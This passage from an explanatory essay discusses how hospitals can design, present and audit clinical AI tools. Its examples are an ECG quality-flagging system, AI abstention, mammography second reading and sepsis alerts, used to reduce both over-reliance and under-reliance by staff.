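Schlicker and colleagues don't describe telling participants the right answers. If participants never learned them, that may be one reason so few noticed that the AI was failing. Feedback could correct both over-trust and under-trust, but only if it covers the cases people don't normally hear back about.

If the Brazilian quality system performs as reported, a technician who makes 400 recordings a month will see about 19 flags, six of them wrong. The system will also miss about 17 unreadable recordings. She may notice the false flags because she can see that those traces are clean, but she won't hear about a missed recording unless a doctor sends it back. To her, the system's main fault will seem to be that it flags too much, although it misses nearly three times as many recordings as it wrongly flags.

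Her clinic could send her a few examples each month of both kinds of mistake, along with some correct flags. A doctor would need to judge the recordings without knowing whether the system had flagged them. The clinic would also have to keep the original when a technician repeats a recording, because otherwise nobody could tell whether the repeat was necessary.

Feedback takes doctors' time, and it can mislead when there are few cases. A technician who hears about two false flags in a week may start ignoring the other flags. A monthly total beside the examples would help her see how typical they are. Overall scores alone don't seem to be enough, as the prostate radiologists who received them didn't become significantly more accurate.

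### Passing hard cases to a human

An AI that abstains withholds answers that are likely to be wrong, so nobody can follow them. The 2025 study of selective prediction found that wrong AI output lowered clinicians' accuracy by ten points, and concluded that abstention reduces this harm overall.

Having an AI pass difficult cases to a doctor improves accuracy only if the doctor is better at those cases than the AI. Suppose an AI is right on 95% of 900 straightforward scans and 60% of 100 difficult ones. If it answers all of them, 915 answers are right. If it passes the difficult scans to a doctor who reads 80% of them correctly, the total rises to 935, but this requires 100 extra readings. If the doctor is right on only 55% of them, the total falls to 910.

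Staff can also misread an abstention. If the screen stays blank, a busy doctor may assume the AI found nothing wrong. The screen should show "not assessed" and any reason, such as "poor image" or "patient younger than any in the training data".

In breast screening, disagreement between a radiologist and an AI can also determine which cases need a second person. The review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) describes a simulation based on more than 280,000 mammograms. A radiologist read each one, and the AI counted as the second reader only if it agreed. Otherwise, the mammogram went to a second radiologist. This maintained screening performance and reduced the number of second human readings by up to 87%. However, if the radiologist and the AI miss the same cancer, no second radiologist checks the mammogram.

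The review also describes a field study that used the AI only after two radiologists had read each mammogram as usual. If both cleared the woman but the AI flagged her mammogram, a third reader decided. This found between 0.7 and 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women, with few extra recalls. The first two radiologists had already given their opinions, so the AI's result couldn't lead them to drop a correct suspicion. This design keeps the benefit of judging first without asking anyone to reverse their own decision, but it needs a third person's time.

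Triage systems need a similar route to a human. In a simulation described in the review, AI triage cut the average wait for reports on critical chest X-rays from 80.1 to 35.6 minutes. Without safeguards, however, the longest waits could grow, because a critical X-ray that the AI wrongly marks as routine goes to the back of the queue. A simple safeguard is a maximum wait, after which a person looks at the X-ray regardless of how the AI classified it.

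### What sepsis alerts leave to the nurses

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is hard to recognise early because signs such as fever and a fast heart rate have many causes. Sepsis Watch, which Duke University Hospital in North Carolina introduced in its emergency department, estimates each patient's risk of sepsis. It doesn't explain individual scores. Instead, specially trained nurses monitor them and phone the emergency doctor about patients at high risk.

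Before calling the doctor about an alarm, a nurse can read the patient's chart. She can then tell the doctor that the patient's blood pressure has been dropping since noon, or that the fever is probably due to a recent operation. The doctor can ask her questions, which isn't possible with a number on a screen. This can reduce both over-trust and under-trust, because the nurse can filter out some false alarms and make a correct one harder to ignore.

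Her account explains the patient's condition, not the AI's score. If she looks for signs of sepsis because the score is high, she will often find some, which may make a wrong alert more persuasive. If she finds none, she may dismiss a patient in whom the AI has detected something she can't see. The hospital therefore needs to record the alerts she didn't pass on and what happened to those patients, and it also has to pay for her time.

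*MDEF-AI*, which proposes a way of evaluating clinical AI, cites Sendak and colleagues, who concluded from their own experience of deploying such systems that most failures came from organisation and from how people interacted with the system, not from the algorithm. *Artificial intelligence should genuinely support clinical reasoning and decision making* uses the example of sepsis to argue that AI should fit into existing workflows instead of being a separate tool. These are informed judgements, not comparisons of hospitals with and without nurses in this role.

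For *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, researchers observed care teams and asked clinicians to think aloud while using AI. Clinicians used the AI's information at different points in a decision, rather than in a fixed sequence, to interpret measurements, assess the patient's overall condition and evaluate treatment plans. A rule that the AI always gives its advice before or after clinicians form their own judgment is difficult to apply when a decision takes all day and the patient's condition keeps changing.

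Reliance is also hard to measure in field studies. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a real-world randomised trial, looked for signs that doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments. A classifier couldn't reliably distinguish notes written with the chatbot's help from notes written without it, which the researchers call compelling evidence against direct copying. But doctors who ignored useful information from the chatbot would also have written notes that looked like those written without it, so the result is little help in detecting under-reliance.

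### One system, four views

The ECG quality system shows how a hospital could combine these designs. Everyone deals with the same flag, but each group could misunderstand it differently.

| View | What it shows | What it omits | Mistaken belief it guards against |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Technician** | The trace, any flag and a saliency map over the suspected fault | The model card, and confidence scores until the hospital has checked them | "No flag means the recording is fine" |
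| **Clinician** | The final trace, whether the system flagged it and whether the technician repeated it | The saliency map | "Someone has certified this trace" |
| **Executive** | Missed recordings, false flags and repeats for each clinic, machine and age group | Individual traces and the overall accuracy figure | "It is 94% accurate, so it works well" |
| **Patient** | What the program checks, why a repeat may be needed and who reads the ECG | Accuracy figures and saliency maps | "The computer has found something wrong with my heart" |

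**The technician** needs to act before the patient leaves. For a flagged recording, the screen shows, "Possible fault in the red area. Check the electrode and repeat if you can." For other recordings, it shows, "No fault detected. Check the trace yourself." There is no green tick. For patients over 80, it also shows a note that the system has had little testing on people of that age.

**The clinician** sees a short history of the recording, such as "flagged, repeated once, second recording not flagged" or "flagged, not repeated because the patient was too ill". Without it, she might assume that every recording she receives has passed a reliable check. The screen omits the saliency map, which marks interference, because a doctor looking for heart disease could mistake the red area for an abnormality. The screen links to the model card and the original recording.

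**The executive** sees the share of unreadable recordings that the system misses, which the 94% figure does not show. Her page also gives the number of recordings behind each figure. If a clinic has had only five unreadable recordings from patients over 80, the page shows "too few to judge".

**The patient** gets two or three sentences from the technician or on a card: "A computer program checks whether your recording is clear enough to read. It doesn't look for heart disease. If we repeat the test, it is usually because of a loose contact or movement, and a doctor will read the result." The card also says whom to ask. Telling patients that the program doesn't look for heart disease also prevents false reassurance, because a patient whose recording wasn't flagged might otherwise think the computer had found her heart healthy.

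#### What the hospital should log

To detect both errors, the hospital needs to know what the technician thought before seeing the system's output, what the system did, what the technician did next and whether the recording was readable. On one recording in ten, the technician can press "readable" or "unreadable" before the output appears. A doctor later judges the original recording without knowing about the flag.

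| Technician's first judgement | System | Technician's action | Doctor's judgement | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unreadable** | No flag | Sends it | Unreadable | Over-reliance |
| **Readable** | Flag | Repeats it | Readable | Over-reliance |
| **Readable** | Flag | Sends it | Unreadable | Under-reliance |
| **Unreadable** | No flag | Repeats it | Readable | Under-reliance |

When technicians send a flagged recording, they should also log the reason, such as an emergency or disagreement with the flag. The log should include the software version, the type of machine and the patient's age group, so that the hospital can see where mistakes occur. Flags are rare enough for doctors to review every flagged recording in the sample, along with a random selection of the unflagged ones.

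The table won't show that a technician has otherwise stopped checking recordings, because she will still look carefully when she has to give her opinion before seeing the software's. The hospital can detect this by comparing the recordings on which she had to judge first with the rest. If 44 in 1,000 unflagged recordings turn out to be unreadable in the first group and 87 in 1,000 in the second, she has probably been relying on the system to check for her.
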